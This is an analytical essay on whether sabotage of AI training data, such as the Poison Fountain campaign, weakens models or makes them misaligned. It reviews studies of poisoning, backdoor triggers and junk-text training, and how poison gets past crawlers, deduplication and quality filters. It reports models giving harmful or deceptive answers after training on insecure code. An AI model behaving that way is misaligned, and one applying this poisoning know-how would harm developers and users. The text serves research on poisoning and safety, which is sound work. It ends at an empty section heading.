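# Does sabotage meant to weaken AI make it less aligned instead?

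## How a model gets its skills and its alignment, and what sabotage could damage

Data poisoning means placing data in an AI system's training set to change the resulting system. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because their developers train them on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Some opponents of AI now publish flawed text, especially flawed computer code, hoping that models trained on it will perform worse.

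Saboteurs who feed a model flawed code to weaken it may instead leave it just as capable but less trustworthy, and more likely to deceive its users or give them dangerous advice. This is plausible because, in experiments from 2025 onwards, training models on insecure code alone led them to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Whether a saboteur damages skill or trustworthiness depends partly on which stage of training the data reaches, and the stages differ enormously in size and purpose.

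### From web pages to a base model

Most developers release little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, releases nearly all of the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Automatic filters removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Another program then scored the remaining pages for quality, so the team could repeat the best and drop the worst. None of these filters runs code to see whether it works. Web pages made up 76% of the final mix, and code from GitHub, where programmers store and share projects, made up 6.9%.

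Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this corpus. The model receives the text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Learning to predict text teaches a model a great deal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the method of long multiplication. Predicting code likewise requires programming skills, but if a file contains a bug, the best prediction of that file contains the bug too.

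Many developers now add midtraining, which continues pretraining on more carefully chosen text. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, this took 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, and raised the average score on code from 19.8 to 31.9 and on mathematics from 23.5 to 59.8. A small, well-chosen share of the training text can evidently add far more skill than its size would suggest. The result is a base model, meaning a model that has been through pretraining but not post-training. It is good at continuing text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

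### From base model to assistant

Post-training supplies the rest. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their model on example conversations in which the assistant answers well. They then trained it on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same question, to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Finally, they used rewards. In this step the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result (for code, by running it against tests), and training favours attempts that scored well. Other developers use a reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, as the checker. The order of the steps also varies.

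The stages of training use very different amounts of data. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in midtraining and 330 billion in fine-tuning on examples. That is roughly 46 tokens of pretraining for each token of examples, and K2-Horizon used a lot of examples. A company or researcher who fine-tunes a finished model may use only a few thousand examples. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the computer scientist Maarten Buyl described the two scales of data as "many orders of magnitude apart".

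*K2-Horizon* credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and its general language ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make this claim precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure what a model still lacks for a task by the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The true minimum can't be computed, so they search for short programs and treat the shortest one found as an upper limit. Pretraining made strong scores possible on mathematics, translation and following instructions, though sometimes only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that it makes skills the model already has from pretraining easier to use.

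That is a little too simple. Critics of the hypothesis point to tasks on which performance keeps improving through extensive post-training. For example, Olmo 3's largest reasoning model scored 75.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after training on examples and 83.5 after training with rewards. The hypothesis also uses "alignment" to mean fitting a model to a task or format, so it is not evidence about honesty or harm.

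On the usual view, alignment in the sense that matters here comes mostly from post-training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes pretraining as giving a model both capabilities and tendencies, and developers then use examples and human feedback to curb the unwanted tendencies. Marks and colleagues describe the same division in terms of personas, the characters a model can act as when it answers. In their account, pretraining on novels, forums and news teaches a model to imitate a vast range of people, pleasant and unpleasant, and post-training then refines one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

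The Olmo 3 results fit this fairly well. The same reasoning model had a safety score of 64.8 after training on examples and 68.8 after training with rewards. When the team ran the reward stage about three times as long, the safety score rose to 83.6, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, barely changed (83.5 before, 83.3 after). Late training can evidently raise safety without changing coding ability much, but these results don't show whether it can lower safety in the same way.

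Pretraining still affects alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch and varied only what the corpus contained about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the corpus, raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI instead lowered it to 9%. The rise to 51% did not carry over to a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents. After identical post-training, the model trained on the good examples was still the best behaved. So a saboteur whose text reaches only the pretraining corpus could in principle affect alignment as well as skill.

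### Measuring competence and alignment

Competence, or capability, is how well a model can do tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and report the share that the model gets right. They test programming more directly, by running the model's code and checking whether it does what the problem asked. Scores vary from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their tests three times on 14 models and found a typical spread (one standard deviation) of about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A one-point drop on GPQA after poisoning may therefore be random variation rather than a loss of competence.

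Alignment is how far a model's behaviour fits what its developers and users intend, which includes honesty and avoiding harm. It has no answer key, so researchers count bad answers instead. Much of the later evidence relies on a method from the group that discovered the effect of insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) asked a model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acted as judge and rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. The result is the share of answers that the judge finds misaligned.

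Such a rate is limited because, as Betley and colleagues concede, a model acting as judge may miss things a person would catch, and their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Offering two fixed choices, as Tice and colleagues did, removes the need for a judge but doesn't show what the model would have said without them.

Training on bad data can also leave a model confused, and a confused model produces alarming answers because it has lost competence. If it answers a question about a sick child with a jumble of medical phrases, some of them dangerous, the judge may well score the answer as harmful. Counting such answers would mean classifying every badly damaged model as misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore used a second judge to rate each answer's coherence and threw out those that scored too low.

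Betley and colleagues found that even coherent answers can mislead. When they fine-tuned a base model on insecure code, it replied to every question with code, so they had to rephrase the questions as part of a programming task. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model might list harmless plans but include a command that deletes every file on the computer. The judges usually rated such answers coherent and misaligned. The researchers did not count them, because the model was only repeating the habit it had just learned, and they raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 to exclude them. They also note that when OpenAI researchers trained a model on wrong answers written by people, the resulting misalignment was closely correlated with incoherence. In such cases, much of the result depends on the coherence filter, so readers need to know what share of the answers it removed.

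### Four things that poison can do

NIST defines poisoning broadly, as an attack on a system during its training, and sorts attacks by their effect on the finished system. Four outcomes matter for this question: no effect, lower competence, broad misalignment and a hidden backdoor. A small invented function shows how they differ.

```
def copy_file(source, destination):
    text = open(source).read(1000)
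    open(destination, "w").write(text)
```

A function is supposed to copy a file, but it copies only the first 1,000 characters and silently drops the rest. This code is buggy, meaning that it fails to do what it should but shows no sign of harmful intent. Suppose many functions like it end up in a model's training data, and a user later asks the model for a way to copy files.

Quite possibly nothing has changed, because the filters removed the flawed functions or correct ones outnumbered them. The user then gets code that copies the whole file.

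If the poison has made the model less competent, the user gets something like the function above and discovers the mistake when a long report arrives with its second half missing. Other programs the model writes also fail more often. The model is otherwise as polite and honest as before, and admits the mistake when the user points it out. This is the result the saboteurs want. NIST calls it availability poisoning, an indiscriminate loss of performance, and says developers can usually detect it because scores on their ordinary tests fall. NIST also says the simplest version, giving training examples the wrong labels, may require poisoning a large proportion of the data.

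A broadly misaligned model may copy the file perfectly, but later, when the user mentions being bored, recommend something that could put them in hospital. Coding benchmarks would show little or no sign of this misalignment; detecting it would take questions like those of Betley and colleagues. It doesn't fit well into NIST's scheme, because it is as indiscriminate as availability poisoning but lacks the fall in test scores that makes such poisoning detectable. In the experiments, it came from insecure code, which works but contains a security weakness the user was not told about. In one published example, the function copies the whole file and then lets every user of the computer read and change the copy. Code that simply doesn't work, like the earlier function, would not necessarily have the same effect.

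A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. Here the user would get a correct function unless the request contained, say, the name of a particular company, in which case the function would stop copying at 1,000 characters. The hidden behaviour can also be misalignment. Betley and colleagues produced models that gave harmful answers only when the question contained a chosen trigger. Neither coding benchmarks nor misalignment questions would reveal a backdoor unless they included its trigger.

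## Who tries to sabotage AI through its data, and what reaches the model

### Poison Fountain

The best-known campaign to use flawed code to make models less competent is Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. The technology news site The Register broke the story, citing an anonymous source inside the project. Futurism, summarizing that report, wrote that the source said the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, also cites The Register and says five people are involved. The claim that AI companies' own staff are behind the campaign therefore seems to come from a single source.

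The project's website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its members agree there with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The insider told The Register that "what's left is weapons", because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

Website owners take part by putting hidden links in their pages. AI companies collect text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find, and the hidden links lead these crawlers to the poisoned data. The insider described this data as code with logic errors and other bugs, and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the errors as subtle. Betley and colleagues used insecure code rather than buggy code, so their result doesn't automatically carry over to Poison Fountain.

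Campaigners are encouraged by an Anthropic study, reported by Nolan (2025) in Fortune, which found that a few hundred documents can poison even the largest models. However, the study tested a hidden trigger, not a general loss of skill.

### Other saboteurs and their motives

Some people spread Poison Fountain's data for reasons different from the project's. Weeks's *Miasma* is a free program that traps crawlers in an endless chain of pages filled with Poison Fountain's code. Weeks has no connection with Poison Fountain and doesn't mention human extinction. Weeks objects that AI companies copy the whole web without asking: "If you have a public website, they are already stealing your work." Site owners also pay for the traffic when crawlers download the same pages repeatedly.

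Artists and writers also object to the copying and fear for their jobs. In Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026), three Monash University academics cite a British description of generative AI as "industrial scale theft" that threatens more than 2.4 million creative jobs. They see poisoning as part of a long tradition of sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning may be ethical as civil disobedience even where it is illegal, and think US or British computer misuse laws might apply.

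Artists' tools work differently from Poison Fountain. Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, alter an image slightly so that a model learns the wrong things from it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that they offer much protection. He cites research in which simple steps, such as resizing the picture, got past defences of this kind. The artist has to settle on one defence, while the copier can try many ways past it. Still, an artist is satisfied if a developer notices the altered pictures and leaves them out of the training data, whereas Poison Fountain fails if its code is left out, because the code can only do damage if a developer trains on it.

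*Mess AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also stems from fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that the movement to pause AI is failing because a pause needs nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas anyone can publish bad data on their own. Training on enough of this data is meant to make language models too unreliable for long real-world tasks, which would prevent a superintelligence based on them.

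It is hard to tell which motive is most common. In *AI Resistance* (speckx, 2026), a thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter argued that most opponents of AI don't fear superintelligence, because that would mean believing the industry's hype. Others replied that the opposition is too varied to generalise about, but neither side gave figures.

The largest group, the Reddit community r/poisonai, may be acting partly for fun. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write absurd stories in the style of news and hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the headline "FDA rules vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup". Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against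 the group because the posts are "clearly satire".

An AI system did repeat one of these stories as fact. In June 2026 members invented a story that President Trump had died of rabies, and a site called WKNA49 ran it as news. Search Assist, which writes short answers to questions on the search engine DuckDuckGo, then told users that Trump was dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo replied that pranksters had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

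DuckDuckGo's model most likely read the false article when a user asked the question, and training probably played no part, although AdNews wrote that the model had absorbed the story. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and composes an answer from what it finds, and the error disappeared once the article was gone. The same explanation fits a case that Schneier relays in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, despite the title. A journalist published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later, too soon for a large model to have been retrained.

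### From a poisoned page to a trained model

Propaganda provides better evidence that planted text can get into training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied Olmo 3's web pages. The auditors found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. They then tested the base model of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and in some cases got it to reproduce such material almost word for word. Text published for political ends can therefore get through a large developer's whole process and leave a trace in the model. But a model that can recite an article hasn't necessarily become less capable or less honest. Propaganda is also fluent prose, which a filter for spam and gibberish is unlikely to reject.

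The first obstacle for buggy code is getting crawlers to collect it. Weeks advises site owners to post the standard notice for keeping crawlers and search engines out of the trap. Crawlers that obey the notice never receive the code, so *Miasma* can only affect developers whose crawlers ignore the notice, or who buy or download data from someone whose crawlers do.

Developers then remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, this step discarded three quarters of the remaining web documents. Poison Fountain's website asks supporters to help by "caching and retransmitting" its data, but if many sites pass on identical copies, a developer will discard nearly all of them. However, a commenter in atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, posted the week of the launch, reported that a language model generates the code and that the output is very different every time. If so, removing duplicates would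 filter out much less of it.

The most disputed point is whether quality filters would catch the rest, and there is little evidence. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* states that AI companies filter, clean and review their datasets, but gives no figures. Several commenters in atomic128's thread thought the poison would be trivial to remove. One proposed measuring how predictable the text is and how far its word sequences depart from normal ones, or asking a small language model whether a page makes sense. Another described well-funded teams that train small models to test which data improves performance.

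The statistical methods should work well on gibberish but seem much less suited to a program with a plus sign where a minus should be, since it contains almost the same words in the same order as the correct version. To make this point, a commenter posted a sample of the project's code, a short program about satellites, and asked whether anyone could find the mistakes at a glance. Someone soon listed wrong constants, inverted operations and comments that contradicted themselves. So an attentive programmer could find the errors in that sample, and a capable language model presumably could too. But checking code this way takes far more work than scoring a page for quality, and a developer would have to do it for an enormous number of files. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how often a developer's filters catch subtly wrong code.

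A more general argument against the campaign, made in speckx's thread, is that poison offered to the public is also available to AI companies, which can use it as free examples to train a detector. The detector needn't be precise, because a developer can throw out some good data along with the bad. Critics replied that not every pattern is learnable, and that a company will only build a detector if the damage costs it more than the repair. The second reply is stronger for obscure topics, where a company may not care about a few wrong answers, than for code, which AI companies sell as one of their main products. But a commenter in the other thread pointed out a limit to filtering: "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve." Stricter filters remove more useful text, so the campaign might make training data more expensive even if very little poison gets through.

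Whatever survives is mixed with far more text from other sources. Weeks gives an example in which a crawler leaves *Miasma* after taking about 100,000 poisoned pages. That is about one page for every 388,000 of the 38.8 billion documents that remained after Olmo 3's first filters. The comparison is rough because many sites could run the program, and because code was only a small part of Olmo 3's final mix, so the poison would make up a larger share of the code than of the whole corpus. But programmers have always published buggy code, so models already learn from a great deal of it that nobody wrote as sabotage.

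Later training can also repair some of the damage. A commenter in atomic128's thread argued that most recent gains come from post-training with rewards. If a model has learned bad habits from buggy code in pretraining, its programs will fail the tests at that stage, and training will correct them. Another commenter objected that developers must keep returning to recent web data to keep a model's knowledge up to date, and so remain exposed. Both may be right. But these tests only check whether the code works, so they protect competence and do nothing directly for alignment.

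No one appears to have measured an effect of Poison Fountain, *Miasma* or r/poisonai on the training of any released model. This would be difficult, since most developers keep their training data secret and an outsider can't retrain the model without the poison.

These barriers also vary between developers. DFRLab notes that Common Crawl matters most to developers outside the leading companies, and expects the next open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, to be the most likely to be trained on it without rigorous filtering. If that is correct, poison on the open web is more likely to damage small and open projects than the large companies that most campaigners have in mind. One commenter in atomic128's thread worried, for much the same reason, that the campaign would strengthen the industry's dominant companies.

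### Warnings, and how supporters answer them

Commenters on the Hacker News thread objected within hours of its opening that sabotage might make AI more dangerous. One predicted that the leading developers would carry on regardless, and told supporters that they were merely "contributing to models being unstable and unsafe". Another asked what would happen if someone followed a poisoned model's medical advice and died.

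One supporter welcomed the prospect of worse models: "Loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough." Another argued that the longer AI stays worse, the more time people have to stop it. As for the patient, one commenter replied that taking medical advice from a language model is already unsafe, and another said that several people have to make decisions before bad training data can kill anyone.

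The answer about trust only works if users notice that the model has become worse, and the Monash academics doubt that they would. They support poisoning in some circumstances, but warn that people trust AI systems too much and may keep relying on a compromised one, which would add to the harms poisoning is meant to resist. TechRadar's main concern is systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. Its example is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice on everything except one condition, so users would have little reason to suspect a problem.

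A different weakness of the argument about gaining time is that it assumes poison makes models less competent. If a poisoned model stays just as capable but becomes less honest or more willing to do harm, the campaign gains no time and makes the technology more dangerous. A site owner who is angry about crawlers might tolerate that risk, but the outcome would be close to the worst possible for Poison Fountain's members, who believe that machine intelligence threatens humanity.

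Most of the public warnings are that the model will become less competent and give wrong answers, which would hurt the people who depend on it. The commenter who wrote of "unsafe" models came closest to raising a concern about alignment, but didn't explain how buggy code would make a model unsafe. Poison Fountain's members do not appear to have replied publicly to either concern. The replies in the thread come from anonymous sympathisers, none of whom considers that a poisoned model could keep its skills.

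## How much flawed data lowers competence

### Flawed code in ordinary training data

Supporters of poisoning assume that a model trained on bad code becomes a worse programmer. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this by training the same model on public code with and without its flawed parts. They took 4.4 million Python functions, each with a short description of its purpose, from The Stack, a large public collection of code. They searched the functions for known kinds of flaw using a program called Semgrep, which flagged 4.98% of them. Another 0.84% were not valid Python.

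The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open coding model, on the whole collection and a second copy on the collection without the flagged and invalid functions. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. So the first copy produced flaws at roughly the rate they appeared in its training data, and cleaning the data removed more than half of them. The rest may come from pretraining, since Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the original model's functions before any fine-tuning.

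The flawed functions hardly changed the model's ability to solve problems. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with tests, the copy trained on everything solved 51% and the copy trained on clean data solved 50%. The original model solved 39%, so the copy trained on everything still learned a good deal from the rest of its data. HumanEval is too small to rule out slight harm, because one percentage point is fewer than two problems.

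These results suggest that poison made of bad code would teach a model bad habits more readily than make it incapable. But they provide little evidence about the logic errors that Poison Fountain reportedly spreads, because only about 6% of the flagged functions had correctness problems, such as changing a list while looping over it. More than half merely departed from good practice, for example by opening a file without specifying its text encoding. A fifth had security weaknesses. Most of this code does its job, so removing it was unlikely to raise test scores much.

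If real bugs carry over from training data to output at a similar rate, a saboteur who added bugs to an extra 1% of a model's training functions would make roughly an extra 1% of its output buggy. Users might notice, but the model would still be largely competent. This is an extrapolation, since Improta and colleagues didn't add any bugs.

Other research also shows that flaws in training data tend to reappear in the output. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on code quality and found 14 that link incorrect, incomplete or outdated training code to incorrect output. Ten papers, including two of those 14, link vulnerable training code to vulnerable output. The measured effects are often small. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, for example, cleaning the data lowered the share of generated functions with syntax errors from 7.13% to 6.68%.

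Flawed code can still reduce competence. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) trained models on successively cleaner versions of a Python dataset. According to the review, they kept the model design and the amount of training the same, and the models wrote correct programs more often after code that failed to compile was removed from the dataset. But a saboteur can't rely on such errors, because a developer can find them automatically. The bugs in Poison Fountain's code are supposed to be subtle.

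*Magicoder* (2023), by contrast, reports no visible harm from unfinished code. About 7,000 of its 75,000 training examples, or more than 9%, contained unfinished code. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 on a stricter version of HumanEval after training on the full dataset and 54.9 after training without those examples, a difference of about one problem.

He and colleagues are cautious about causes because many of the papers they reviewed changed several things at once or lacked access to the training data, and researchers may be less likely to publish cleaning methods that failed. Even so, the review reports some large effects of data quality. In one case, a hand-checked set of security fixes gave better results on both correctness and security than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

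### Code designed to spoil a dataset

The largest losses come from poison that researchers designed to lower competence. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, a tool for code owners who want other people to use their code but not train models on it. FunPoison adds superfluous code that leaves every function working. When the team applied it to 10% of the functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, the library still passed all 57,764 tests.

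The team then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on 100,000 Java functions. The model solved 31% of a set of Java problems before this training and 38% after training on clean functions. When FunPoison had altered 10% of the functions, the model solved only 20% of the problems, about a third fewer than before fine-tuning. Two 7-billion-parameter models each scored eight points lower after poisoned training than after clean training. On a second benchmark, the 1.3B model scored 16% instead of 41%.

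An older tool called CoProtector damages code in obvious ways, for example by making it invalid or mixing in pieces of other programs. In the same experiments, this had a noticeable effect only when the team damaged every function in the dataset. At lower rates, the model still gained from fine-tuning. So plainly broken code did less harm than working code with unnecessary parts.

Xiao and colleagues think the model learned to add similar superfluous fragments to its own programs, and most programs containing them failed their tests. The amount of poison doesn't explain the damage by itself, because a control version that also put the same fragments in 10% of the functions, but used them differently, left the score at 38%.

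FunPoison comes closest to what saboteurs want, but under much more favorable conditions than theirs. The owner of a dataset can alter a tenth of it, whereas someone publishing code on the web can expect to supply only a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. The team leaves open whether the effect would survive pretraining from scratch or training with rewards. They measured only whether the models' programs worked, and nobody seems to have checked whether training on FunPoison's code also makes models less honest or more willing to do harm.

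### Junk text and both kinds of harm

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured both the competence and the alignment of models trained on junk text instead of flawed code. They continued pretraining four finished assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter/X. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers so that it would behave like an assistant again.

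The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts, replies or quotes. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality and counted clickbait, conspiracy theories and superficial content as junk. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time. Each dataset had about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers also mixed junk and control posts to make datasets that were 20%, 50% or 80% junk.

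The table shows the results for short, popular posts. Each cell gives the score after training on control posts only, then the score after training on junk only. The reasoning test consists of school science questions that the model answers step by step, and the long-text test requires finding and combining information in a long passage. For the two safety tests, GPT-4o judged how far the model went along with harmful requests, and a higher score means more risk.

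| Model | Reasoning | Long text | Risk on AdvBench | Risk on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 63.4 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 51.0 → 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 65.8 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 51.0 → 53.8 |

Averaged over the four models, reasoning scores fell by 7.5 points and long-text scores by 11.0, while risk scores rose by 11.6 points on AdvBench and 6.3 on HH-RLHF. By these numbers, competence and safety suffered about equally, but the comparison is crude because accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, while risk is a judge's rating on a scale.

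The intermediate doses separate safety loss from competence loss somewhat better. With 20% junk, Llama 3 8B did about as well on all four tests as it did with none. With 50% junk, its AdvBench risk was 89.0, as high as with pure junk. Its reasoning score had fallen by only 2.8 points, compared with 14.9 with pure junk, and its long-text score had fallen by about half as much as it did with pure junk. So in this model, safety declined at a lower dose than reasoning did. At 50%, Qwen2.5 7B also lost more safety than competence, but with pure junk its AdvBench risk dropped back almost to the control level. These risk scores are evidently noisy, so no single one is strong evidence.

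The control groups suggest more strongly that safety is more fragile than competence. Under the second definition, the control posts were those GPT-4o-mini classified as good. After training on them, Llama 3 8B scored 76.6 on reasoning, compared with 77.2 for the original model, and 93.8 on long text, compared with 93.9. But its AdvBench risk rose from 61.4 to 83.8. Risk also rose in two of the other models, by 7.4 and 10.6 points, though it fell by 7.0 in Qwen2.5 7B. No model lost more than 2.4 points on either competence test. Further training itself therefore caused much of the harm to safety, and the junk posts increased it.

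The personality scores came from a multiple-choice test of how the model would behave in everyday situations. Llama 3 8B's score for psychopathy was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular control posts and 75.7 after training on the short, popular junk posts. Its narcissism score was 21.9 with the control posts and 47.0 with junk. These figures are alarming but come from one model. None of the other three scored above 12.2 for psychopathy after training on the same junk, and Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 originally to 2.1. Choosing unpleasant options in a questionnaire is also weaker evidence of misalignment than giving a user harmful advice.

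### How lasting the damage was

Much of the loss in reasoning seems to have come from a new habit of skipping steps. The junk-trained Llama model often answered at once even when the prompt told it to think step by step, and answers with no reasoning made up about three quarters of its mistakes. After six rounds of revising its answers in response to criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When it had to criticise its own answers instead, it made even more mistakes.

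Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the model with more training. They increased the instructions and answers from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still worse than the original, but the gap shrank from about 20 points to 17.3 on reasoning, from about 23 to 9 on long text, and from about 27 to 17.4 on AdvBench risk. Further pretraining on clean web text helped less than the instructions did. These were general-purpose data, and a developer's full post-training, with safety examples and rewards, might repair more.

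Junk data can't account for all of the fall in the reasoning score. Training Llama 3 8B on ordinary web text instead of posts also lowered that score, from 77.2 to 66.6, which is about half of the drop from the original model to the junk-trained one. Ordinary web text had little effect on the long-text score, which was still 90.3.

The damage also depended on how strongly each batch of text changed the model. With a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) one tenth as large, the gap between the junk-trained and control models on long text shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Larger models were only partly protected. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost 5 points on the harder science questions after training on junk, although the team didn't report a control group for it.

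A saboteur's main difficulty is getting enough flawed data into training. In the worst cases, models that had already been post-trained were then trained further on only junk text. That resembles a developer carelessly updating a model on social media, and is very different from a saboteur adding a few bad pages to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Why small doses may do little

Experiments that pretrain models from scratch can show how damage varies with the amount of corrupted data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, for example with gibberish. They compared each pair's perplexity on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the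 poison rate and C and a are fitted constants.

The exponent a determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the poisoned fraction of the data, ε, falls. A simple argument gives a = 2. Training brings a model close to a minimum of its loss, where small changes to its parameters barely affect how well it predicts. A little poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the harm grows in proportion to ε². Reducing the poison from 10% of the data to 1% would then make the harm a hundred times smaller.

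Halder and colleagues prove this for models that respond smoothly to poison, but in their language models the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest this is because a lot of useful information is in rare examples, which a model can't easily learn from without also learning from some of the poison.

The exponent can be calculated exactly for a much simpler model, a form of linear regression, where it depends on how much clean data the model has relative to its size. In one setting, the exponent is 0.67 when clean data is limited, so cutting the dose of flawed data tenfold reduces the harm by a factor of about 5. When clean data is plentiful, the exponent is 1.5, and the same cut reduces the harm by a factor of about 32. The theory therefore supports the idea that plentiful clean data protects against low doses, but its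 application to language models is still a hypothesis. Perplexity also doesn't measure alignment.

Redundancy is the most obvious reason competence might survive flawed data. A large corpus contains so many correct loops, searches and file operations that a few bad ones have little effect. Experiments show that models can tolerate flawed data. Llama 3 8B was unaffected by 20% junk, *Magicoder*'s model was unaffected by 9% unfinished code, and CoProtector's damage to the data had little effect until it covered the whole dataset. These experiments don't show that redundancy is the cause, because none varied the number of clean examples of a skill while keeping the number of flawed ones constant.

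Some indirect evidence suggests that flawed examples could do more harm where there are few correct ones to offset them, because coverage clearly matters. Among the papers He and colleagues examined, more link bad output to missing examples (22) than to defective ones (14). In a test involving changes to the programming language Rust, models solved 56.1% of tasks within their training knowledge and 32.5% of those outside it.

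Errors may also partly cancel out. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) treats a noisy corpus as a mixture of a clean distribution and a noise distribution. Suppose 95 of 100 similar functions copy a whole file and the other five each stop at a different point. A model that learns these frequencies gives the correct version a probability of 95% and each wrong version 1%. It will write the correct version every time if it always chooses the most likely continuation, and about 95% of the time if it samples at random.

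This protection is weaker when many programmers make the same mistake. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completing single lines of code at places prone to bugs produced an average of 1.01 correct completions for every buggy one. Such places may simply be harder, but repetition of the same mistake in the training data could also explain the result. FunPoison may have worked at 10% for a similar reason, since its additions vary in detail but all encourage the same habit. Both explanations are conjecture. If they are right, the variety that helps Poison Fountain's code survive the removal of duplicates could also make it less harmful.

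Post-training that rewards a model for passing tests should also correct some of the bugs it has learned. But no one seems to have published an experiment that pretrained a model on deliberately buggy code and then measured how much of the damage such rewards removed.

Rewarding models for passing tests can also introduce faults. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes models trained to debug programs, with passing the tests as the only reward. After this training, the smallest model left already correct code unchanged 19.3% of the time, down from 30.6%. For the largest, the rate fell from 31.1% to 26.9%. Such rewards would also do little about most of the flaws in the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, because a function with a security weakness or sloppy file handling can still pass its tests.

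## Training on insecure code and the broad misalignment that follows

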